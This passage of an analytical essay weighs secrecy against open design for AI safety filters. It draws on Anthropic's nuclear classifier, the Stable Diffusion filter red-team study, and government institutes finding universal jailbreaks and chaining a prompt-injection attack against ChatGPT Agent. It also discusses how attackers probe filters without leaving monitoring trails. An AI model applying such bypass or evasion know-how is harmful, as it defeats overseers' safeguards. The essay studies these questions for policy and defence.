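This kind of secrecy makes the filters harder to check. In Anthropic's tests, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two published biology sets, and 100% of the questions from an internal trial. Anthropic said it didn't expect the filters to block everything in the published sets, because the makers of those sets had left out the most dangerous material. That explanation is reasonable, but it means outsiders can repeat only the two less important tests.

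In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to misuse its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). If so, the danger the company cites is real. But a count of blocked attempts leaves out any that nobody noticed, so it is weak evidence about how well the filters work or how much their secrecy helps.

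### The nuclear-content filter

The closest AI counterpart to a classified cipher is a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Most companies can't properly test whether a model reveals nuclear secrets, because their staff aren't allowed to know them.

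The NNSA began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a model was running in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After about a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA experts wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

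Anthropic turned the list into a filter, but testing it was hard because the NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the filter, the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the filter.

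Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The filter caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that it passed the other 5.2% of weapons prompts as benign. By then the filter was already monitoring a share of Claude's real traffic as an experiment.

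The figures also reveal something about the test. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, and the filter's only mistakes were the 5.2% of those that it missed, then

1 − 0.052h = 0.962

so h is about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and only 81 harmless. Flagging none of the 81 is a good result, but a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still manage it about 44% of the time.

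A 1% false-positive rate would matter a great deal in practice, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear topics is building a bomb. Suppose one in a thousand is. Out of a million conversations, the filter would catch 948 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 9,990 of the others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic's filter did flag people who were just discussing the news. Anthropic added context with a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together and correctly recognised these as harmless.

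A harder objection is that the NNSA supplied both the list of warning signs and the examples from which Anthropic generated the test prompts. A high score shows that the filter learned what the NNSA had in mind, but a determined weapon builder might ask about something else or ask in a different way. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that invented prompts don't capture well. It also reported that the filter caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test, although the company gave no numbers. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic published the procedure but not the list.

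Some of what secrecy is meant to protect may already be public. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recalls that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work anyway and made it illegal to distribute. Boak answered a similar complaint about ciphers by saying that hostile intelligence services don't see everything, and that the NSA shouldn't collect scattered facts for them, particularly when its name would guarantee that the facts were correct. This is a strong argument for keeping the NNSA's list secret. From the list, a would-be bomb maker could learn which of the many details in public books and papers the government's own experts take seriously, whether or not it also helped anyone get past the filter.

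### Which arguments carry over

Boak admitted that nobody can prove a cipher safe, and this is even more true of filters. The NSA knew of no successful attack on its best ciphers, but when Anthropic launched its filters, it said testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. If a safeguard almost certainly has flaws, delaying their discovery is worth more than it was to the NSA. But a safeguard that depends on this delay doesn't satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle.

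Secrecy may also delay attackers less for AI than for ciphers. Boak's attacker had only intercepted messages and couldn't make the American machine encrypt test messages. Any customer of an AI model has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing more, and can look for weaknesses by trial and error. Adversaries can therefore find flaws in an AI model without its design, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above. The value of secrecy then depends on how much faster attackers work when they have the design, which researchers can measure.

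The argument about stolen keys doesn't apply to stolen weights. A thief could do little with a list of NSA keys without the right machine, but someone with stolen weights can run the model on rented computers. Keeping the architecture secret does little to prevent this, since the thief probably needs to take only a few more files to learn it.

Boak's worry about teaching others applies to an AI system's architecture and training methods, which a developer has reason to hide if it wants to stay ahead of its competitors. For safety filters, teaching others is a reason to share the design. The NSA wanted its adversaries to have weak ciphers, but anyone who fears AI-assisted weapons should want rival companies to have strong filters, because a would-be bomb maker whom Claude refuses to help can try another model. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it said it would share its approach to the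 nuclear filter with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Company staff, like people who handle classified material, are probably more careful with a document marked confidential and less likely to show it to outsiders. Insiders remain a problem, as they were for the NSA. Anthropic now requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the model weights, but the protections it announced in May 2025 were not designed to stop theft by its most trusted insiders or by foreign governments that targeted the company specifically. Boak worried mostly about foreign governments, so a company that can't keep them out doesn't get the main benefit he saw in secrecy.

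Boak's point that a leak to one adversary isn't a leak to all is only partly true of AI. It holds for a government that steals a filter's design and tells nobody. But he was mostly discussing machines, which a spy has to carry off or take apart, whereas a description of a filter is a file that anyone can copy. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Jailbreaks spread even more easily, because a person who finds one may want credit and post it the same day.

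## The case for publishing designs

Boak admitted that the NSA's analysts might have missed attacks that the Soviets could find. People who favour open design draw the opposite conclusion from the same admission. They argue that if designers have probably missed something, as many other people as possible should look for it, preferably before an enemy does.

### The open design rule

The best-known version of this argument for computers is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles is that "the design should not be secret". In *Principles*, Levchenko (2017) still gave students the page that lists all eight.

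Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without worrying that their review will weaken it. A sceptical customer can also check that the system is good enough for his purposes, which no buyer of a STU-III could do. Like Kerckhoffs, they thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret.

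Another of their principles is that designs should be small and simple, because security flaws have to be found by inspection, line by line if necessary. If a word processor deletes the wrong text, users notice and complain. A flaw that allows unauthorised access doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try to get in where they shouldn't. In penetration exercises on many of the general-purpose systems of the day, users got unauthorised access every time.

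Saltzer and Schroeder conceded in a footnote that people used to military security agreed that protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's ignorance, but still wanted to hide the design, because this made a break-in harder and more likely to be noticed. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, defends obscurity on similar grounds. This is a good argument for an AI company that monitors its customers' accounts, since anyone who has to find a filter's gaps by trial and error leaves a trail of refused requests. It doesn't apply to someone who has a copy of the filter, because they can probe it without being monitored.

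### Every secret as a point of failure

Schneier made a more general case for openness. If losing any one of a system's secrets is enough to break it, each additional secret makes the system more fragile. *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), Charles Mann's profile of Schneier in *The Atlantic*, paraphrases his view as "every secret creates a potential failure point".

Suppose that each secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year. With n secrets,

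P(at least one leaks) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 2% for one secret, 18% for ten and 45% for thirty. A good cipher needs only one secret, the key. Schneier's contrasting example was airline security, which depends on dozens, including the design of the cockpit door, the settings of the bomb scanners and the ways onto the tarmac. Different groups of people know each of them, and nobody can compress them all into one key. He preferred measures that still work when everyone knows about them, such as stronger cockpit doors and passengers who fight back.

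An AI model is more like the airport than the cipher, because its developer may be hiding filter thresholds, training methods and test results. But the calculation assumes that one leak is enough for an attacker. If an attacker needs two secrets together, the chance of losing both in a year is only 0.02², or 0.04%, so the second secret adds protection. The STU-III's split key worked on this principle. AI safeguards probably fall between these cases, since someone who learns one filter's threshold may still have to get past another filter. Leaks also aren't really independent, because one disgruntled employee can leak several secrets at once.

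### What customers don't find out

Schneier's argument is about secrets that leak, but a secret that is kept can also do damage, because the people relying on the system don't learn about its faults. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, a draft written for internet engineers, argued that open analysis of ciphers had repeatedly exposed weaknesses the designers hadn't thought of. They also described a weakness in the Domain Name System, which turns website names into network addresses, that people had kept quiet about. Attackers learned of it long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush thought the secrecy had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

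Door locks are an older case. In many office buildings, each worker's key opens one door and the janitor's key opens all of them. *Internet Shield* (2003) recounts how a researcher at AT&T showed that anyone with one office key and access to its lock could make a master key. Locksmiths had known this for more than a century, and so had criminals, according to Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*. The locksmiths were furious with the researcher for telling their customers, who hadn't known. Publication presumably taught the method to some new burglars too, and a landlord can't replace every lock in a week. But secrecy had mostly kept the information from customers.

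A maker might also weaken a secret design on purpose, as some cipher makers have done. The customer can't rule this out by using the product, because a deliberate flaw, like an accidental one, doesn't show in normal use.

Publishing a design also lets other people use it, which is a benefit even if the design has no flaws. Karn and Simpson built their internet key exchange on the one that Diffie and Hellman had published. They named it after FIREFLY but could not build on FIREFLY's design, which was secret.

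### The Stable Diffusion filter

The clearest AI example of an undocumented safeguard is the filter that blacked out explicit images in Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Stability AI released the model with this filter in August 2022. The filter's code was public, but its developers hadn't documented it and had disguised the list of things it looked for. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what the filter did.

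The filter used a second model, CLIP, which turns images and phrases into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that similar meanings get similar lists. It compared the embedding v of each new image with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, using

cos(v, cᵢ) = v·cᵢ / (|v| |cᵢ|)

This measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter blacked out an image if the measure exceeded the threshold for any of the 17 embeddings. Three more embeddings represented subjects needing special care, and the filter lowered the 17 thresholds for any image close to one of those three.

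The developers had published the numbers but not the phrases they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All of them were sexual, and the three special subjects were all depictions of children. Nothing on the list covered violence or gore, so the filter let through violent images, even of children. It was also unreliable on sexual images, since one of the researchers' test prompts got past it about half the time. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden.

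Anyone who could read the list would have noticed within a minute that violence was missing. A company putting the model into an app for schools could easily have assumed that the "safety filter" covered violence and not added its own filter. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about this type of mistake. They advised designers to list what a system permits rather than what it forbids, because an omission from the first kind of list blocks a legitimate user, who complains, while an omission from the second lets things through unnoticed. An image filter can hardly list every harmless picture, so it has to list what it forbids, which makes review by other people more valuable.

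The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had disguised the list to spare users from explicit content. The researchers thought this reason was valid but not sufficient, partly because a hidden list could also conceal censorship. After their paper came out, they learned that a plain version of the list had been in a public repository that nobody had linked to, and it confirmed that they had decoded the filter correctly.

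The study is good evidence of what one crude filter missed, but we can't infer much from it about the filters of 2026, many of which are language models that can read a whole conversation. The developers also weren't relying on secrecy to keep attackers out, and the people it hurt were customers who wanted the filter to work.

### Filters and rules that developers publish

Three years later, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free filters, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy them. Most earlier filters learned a fixed set of rules during training. These two judge each message against a written policy supplied by whoever is using them, so a website can change its rules by editing the policy instead of training a new filter.

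OpenAI developed the gpt-oss-safeguard models with the chat platform Discord, the company SafetyKit and ROOST, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. ROOST is a nonprofit with $27 million to build safety tools for platforms that can't get the ones large companies use. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that conventional filters trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks.

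A filter like this is only as good as its policy, and OpenAI says defining harmful content is one of the biggest challenges developers face. It has therefore published ready-made policies on teenagers' safety for use with the filters. OpenAI also tested the filter models as ordinary chatbots, a use it didn't intend, because it can't stop people who download them from using them that way.

Releasing a filter for others to use is different from publishing the filters and policies that guard OpenAI's own products. It also lets attackers practise on a downloaded copy without leaving a trail of refused requests. That risk seems worth taking for a small forum that would otherwise have no filter.

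OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, which also explains the reasons behind them. A user puzzled by a refusal can check whether the company intended it, and a researcher can test whether the model behaves as intended. An attacker probably learns little from either document about how to get past a filter. Neither document fully describes the design, though, because the rules don't show how the developer trained the model to follow them or how often the training fails.

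### How much developers disclose

Most developers are a long way from open design. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the project's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, though changes of method probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall. In 2024, the organisers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025, the organisers made some questions stricter and had to gather the information on six of the thirteen companies themselves.

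The changes at individual companies are more revealing than the average. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points these companies lost. The stricter questions alone might explain the small losses at Amazon, Anthropic and Google, but they are less likely to explain Meta's, which halved its score. Some companies did stop publishing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

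Customers seem to have some influence on what companies disclose. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine on questions about the data, labour and computing power behind a model. IBM's score is evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, though IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model and has less to lose by disclosing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. Competition might justify keeping training data secret, but it seems a weaker reason for withholding known risks.

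Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Fuller disclosure is possible, since a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

### What outsiders did with OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published something that developers rarely share, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

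L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and N is the number of pieces. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in this formula, the typical probability given to the actual next piece rose from about 37% to 47%.

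In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure for deciding when to slow down. He admitted that the loss figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

Two days later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. Anyone who wants warning of rapid AI progress would want to know about this change, and METR couldn't have calculated it without OpenAI's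 data.

Publication also let people argue with METR. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thought METR had left out the obvious explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, so the steep line might be a company catching up. METR itself soon wondered why two other measures of capability showed no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), it offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output.

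OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic's chief science officer to publish the company's loss curve on 4 December, "responding in kind." Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He also pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

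Even so, OpenAI's record is a good argument for publishing measurements but a weaker one for open design, because it is less clear that publishing the training method would have done as much good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing "at a real cost to itself", but the record only shows competitors how well OpenAI's methods work, and they would still have to discover the methods. Outsiders also have to trust the figures, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

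### Whether anyone looks

All of this assumes that somebody competent will examine what the designer publishes. If each capable reviewer has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of twenty reviewers will find it about 88% of the time. Real reviewers tend to have similar training and miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower.

Schneier accepted this objection. He thought publication had brought little benefit in Kerckhoffs's day, when few people could have analysed a cipher. He believed it is useful when many people are able and willing to evaluate the design, and when others on the same side need to build similar systems and can learn from it. Missile guidance fails the second condition because the people who would gain most from a published algorithm are potential enemies.

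The case for publishing filters is fairly strong on both counts, because many researchers enjoy breaking them and every developer needs one. The case is weaker for a list of the most dangerous routes to a weapon, which is closer to missile guidance. Published architectures and training methods would attract plenty of capable readers, but many of those readers work for competitors. Whether it is good to help them depends on how much one wants AI progress to speed up.

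Some disclosures also attract more interest than others. OpenAI's loss record bore on a question many people were already debating, and Raschka (2026) used it the same day in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A long description of how a company removes duplicates from its training data might go years without a careful reading. Developers can make scrutiny more likely by making it easier. Rando and colleagues asked them to document their safeguards, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones.

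Reviewers also need time before the public starts relying on the design. Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers 12 days before the public release. That might have been long enough for someone to ask about violence, but the developers didn't add the filter until three days before the public release.

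## The case for showing secret designs to chosen examiners

A developer can get a design reviewed before release without publishing it, by showing it in confidence to a few chosen examiners. The US government did this in 1993, when it let a panel of outside cryptographers study Skipjack, the classified cipher in its Clipper chip.

People who favour chosen examiners agree with Boak that a hidden design slows attackers, and with Saltzer and Schroeder that designers miss their own mistakes. They are betting that a small group of capable reviewers will find most of the flaws that the public would, and that the developer will hear about them first. This approach gives up some benefits of publication, because rival companies can't copy a good filter they aren't allowed to see, and customers have to trust the examiners instead of checking the design themselves. How much the examiners can find depends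 on what the developer shows them.

### From black-box access to weights

In early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading companies' models mostly had only the black-box access that any customer has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was too little. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and passing any number of tests doesn't prove that a model has no faults. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

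White-box access is the ability to inspect internals such as weights, code or filter design, and a developer can grant it in steps. A modest first step is to explain how the filters work and show the examiner their scores. A customer whose request fails can't tell which safeguard stopped it or how narrowly. If the filter blocks everything above 0.8, answers that scored 0.81 and 0.99 look the same to the customer. An examiner who sees the scores knows where the filter is weakest.

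The developer can go further and provide versions of the model with some or all of the safeguards removed. Examiners can then find out what harmful help the model could give, and they can test each safeguard separately. Suppose that the model's refusal training fails on one harmful request in a hundred, that the filter also misses one in a hundred, and that the two fail independently. A request gets past both with probability

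0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs n attempts, where

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95

With p = 0.0001, n is about 30,000 attempts. If an examiner can switch off one safeguard at a time, p rises to 0.01 and testing each safeguard takes only about 300 attempts. Real safeguards probably don't fail independently, since an oddly worded request may get past both, so someone still has to test the whole system. But the developer can learn from separate tests which safeguard to repair.

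Examiners who have the weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the model's behaviour, which makes searching for failures much more efficient than guessing. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An examiner who repeats these experiments learns roughly what a thief could get from stolen weights.

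Access to a model's weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries alone can't. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives, but white-box access also lets the auditor check whether its internal activity differs between the two groups. If a program trained on that activity can't tell the groups apart, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to them. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods were imperfect in 2024.

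Examiners also benefit from access to documents about how the developer built and tested the model, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. They can see from internal test results what the company has already tried, and try something else. Examining the training data can also reveal problems. Researchers who examined some widely used datasets found hateful and abusive material that earlier users had overlooked.

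*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also lets examiners test the actual system, whereas documents may describe a slightly different one. On this view, a developer or regulator should ask what a particular audit needs before handing over the weights.

### Keeping the secrets in

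Every examiner is another person who could leak the design. Casper and colleagues proposed several ways to limit this risk. Examiners can run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights. They can write and debug their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer can then run the tests on the real one. The outputs need some care, because certain ones would let an examiner reconstruct the weights piece by piece. Examiners can also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear facilities.

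These measures protect weights better than they protect designs, because an examiner can't memorise billions of numbers but can remember how a filter works after one meeting. To keep the design secret, a developer has to rely on contracts, professional rules and the examiner's discretion, as companies do with financial auditors.

The extra risk depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose that each of them has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. If 20 employees know it, the chance of a leak is

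1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

and adding 20 examiners raises it to about 18%. If 500 employees know it, the chance is already about 92%, and the same 20 examiners add less than one percentage point. A company that circulates its filter design widely among its staff therefore has a weak reason to refuse examiners. The reason is much better for a closely held list of routes to a weapon. Employees may even be the greater risk, as Casper and colleagues point out, because AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

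### What the US and UK institutes saw and found

By September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute had gone well beyond black-box testing. Both government bodies work with developers under voluntary agreements.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full list of what the company shared, though the list doesn't include the weights. The institutes received prototypes of its filters before release and versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also received details of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, the detailed policy on what the filters should block, and direct access to the filters' scores.

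The two teams found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after. One was a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. It exposed such a general problem that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic published no success rates and didn't say how long any of this took, so it is hard to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

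OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the UK institute. From May 2025, the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user. It received prototypes, models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off particular safeguards on request and suspended the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts.

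The UK institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, or trained its filters further. The institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

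CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent and found two. Its team first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Then it combined them with an attack on the AI model. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

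Examiners with this much knowledge are in effect testing whether a safeguard satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle. But OpenAI pointed out that the UK institute's access helped the institute find some failures that real attackers would find much harder to reach. Some of the fixes may therefore have addressed weaknesses that nobody would have exploited. The fixes still seem worth making, since OpenAI can't know which details will stay secret.

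Both companies said that deep access helped, and so did the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But none of the three accounts includes a comparison that isolates the effect of that access. The testers were highly skilled, and they received design details, unprotected models, months of time and regular meetings with the company's engineers together. Any of these could explain much of what they found. CAISI found its two holes while testing the released product, although its team had already learned something about the architecture from early access. A proper comparison would randomly assign similar teams to test the same safeguard with or without the design, and count what each found in the same number of hours.

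### What the rules require

The companies chose to give both institutes this access. Most rules on frontier AI require developers to disclose information, and fewer require them to let anyone test their systems.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law that September, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards. When they release a model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could apparently comply by reporting that it hadn't involved any.

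A developer may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see which reason the developer gave, and an investigator can later ask for the original. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

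According to the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, when there might be enough auditors to do them. The final law has no such requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without an audit requirement, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

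California moved back towards audits in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers. A software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Neither law clearly requires frontier developers to hire these auditors. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, not yet law, that would require developers to hire auditors, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

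In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would require developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk summarises the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk documents and reporting safety incidents. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, and those rules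 may matter as much as the act itself.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of the models themselves. The safety chapter of its code of practice commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their models, though the European Commission says the chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by comparing benchmark results, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could excuse many companies while qualified evaluators are scarce. The code is also optional, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date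 from which the Commission could enforce the act's rules for these models, including by demanding access to them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, has much looser wording. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders only black-box access could sign this without changing its practices. The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation, so a government that wants more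 has to write the standard itself.

Six governments and ten companies signed the declaration on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list a day later had nine governments and nine companies, with Britain and Japan among the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. No companies had to agree to that wording, which may explain why it was stronger.

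### Objections to confidential review

Outside reviews are usually criticised for being too short. A few weeks before a launch isn't long enough to learn a complicated system, and the developer may then use a different version, as Anthropic did with its smaller filters in 2025. The two institutes' work partly addresses this, because it lasted for months and continued after release, and both companies said that this was more useful than a single review. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access". An evaluator who is there all year can at least notice when the filter changes, but few organisations have enough experts to do this at several companies at once.

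A second problem is that the developer usually picks the examiner and can pick a different one next time, so an examiner who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, which American law addresses with rules on conflicts of interest and a public board that oversees auditors. California's register will set standards for auditors' independence, but it covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law and may not cover a team that tries to jailbreak a model. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong reason to find faults, but a developer wants to hide its design from them most of all.

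Even good rules on independence are hard to apply when there are few experts and they often change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to verify companies' claims under SB 53, is an example. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives the companies' reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, and an office that judges technical claims needs people who understand them. But a regulator that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might have hardly any experts left to choose from.

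Keeping the examiners' findings secret is harder to justify than keeping the designs secret. Nearly everything the public knows about the institutes' work at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the two companies. The UK institute's statement is a few short paragraphs that refer readers to the companies' posts, and a NIST (2025) notice about CAISI does the same. The companies probably did not choose to publish their least flattering results.

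A review can make a system safer even if its findings stay secret, and it can give outsiders some reassurance if they know enough about how it was done. Suppose 100 of 1,000 secret designs have a serious flaw. If examiners find 60 of the flaws and the developers fix them all, 40 flawed designs remain, and the chance that a given design is flawed falls from 10% to 4%. If the developers fix only half of the flaws found, it falls to 7%. If they choose lenient examiners who find only 20 flaws, and fix them all, it falls to 8%. In all three cases, a company can truthfully announce that independent experts examined its safeguards, so outsiders can't judge from that announcement alone how much safer the review made them.

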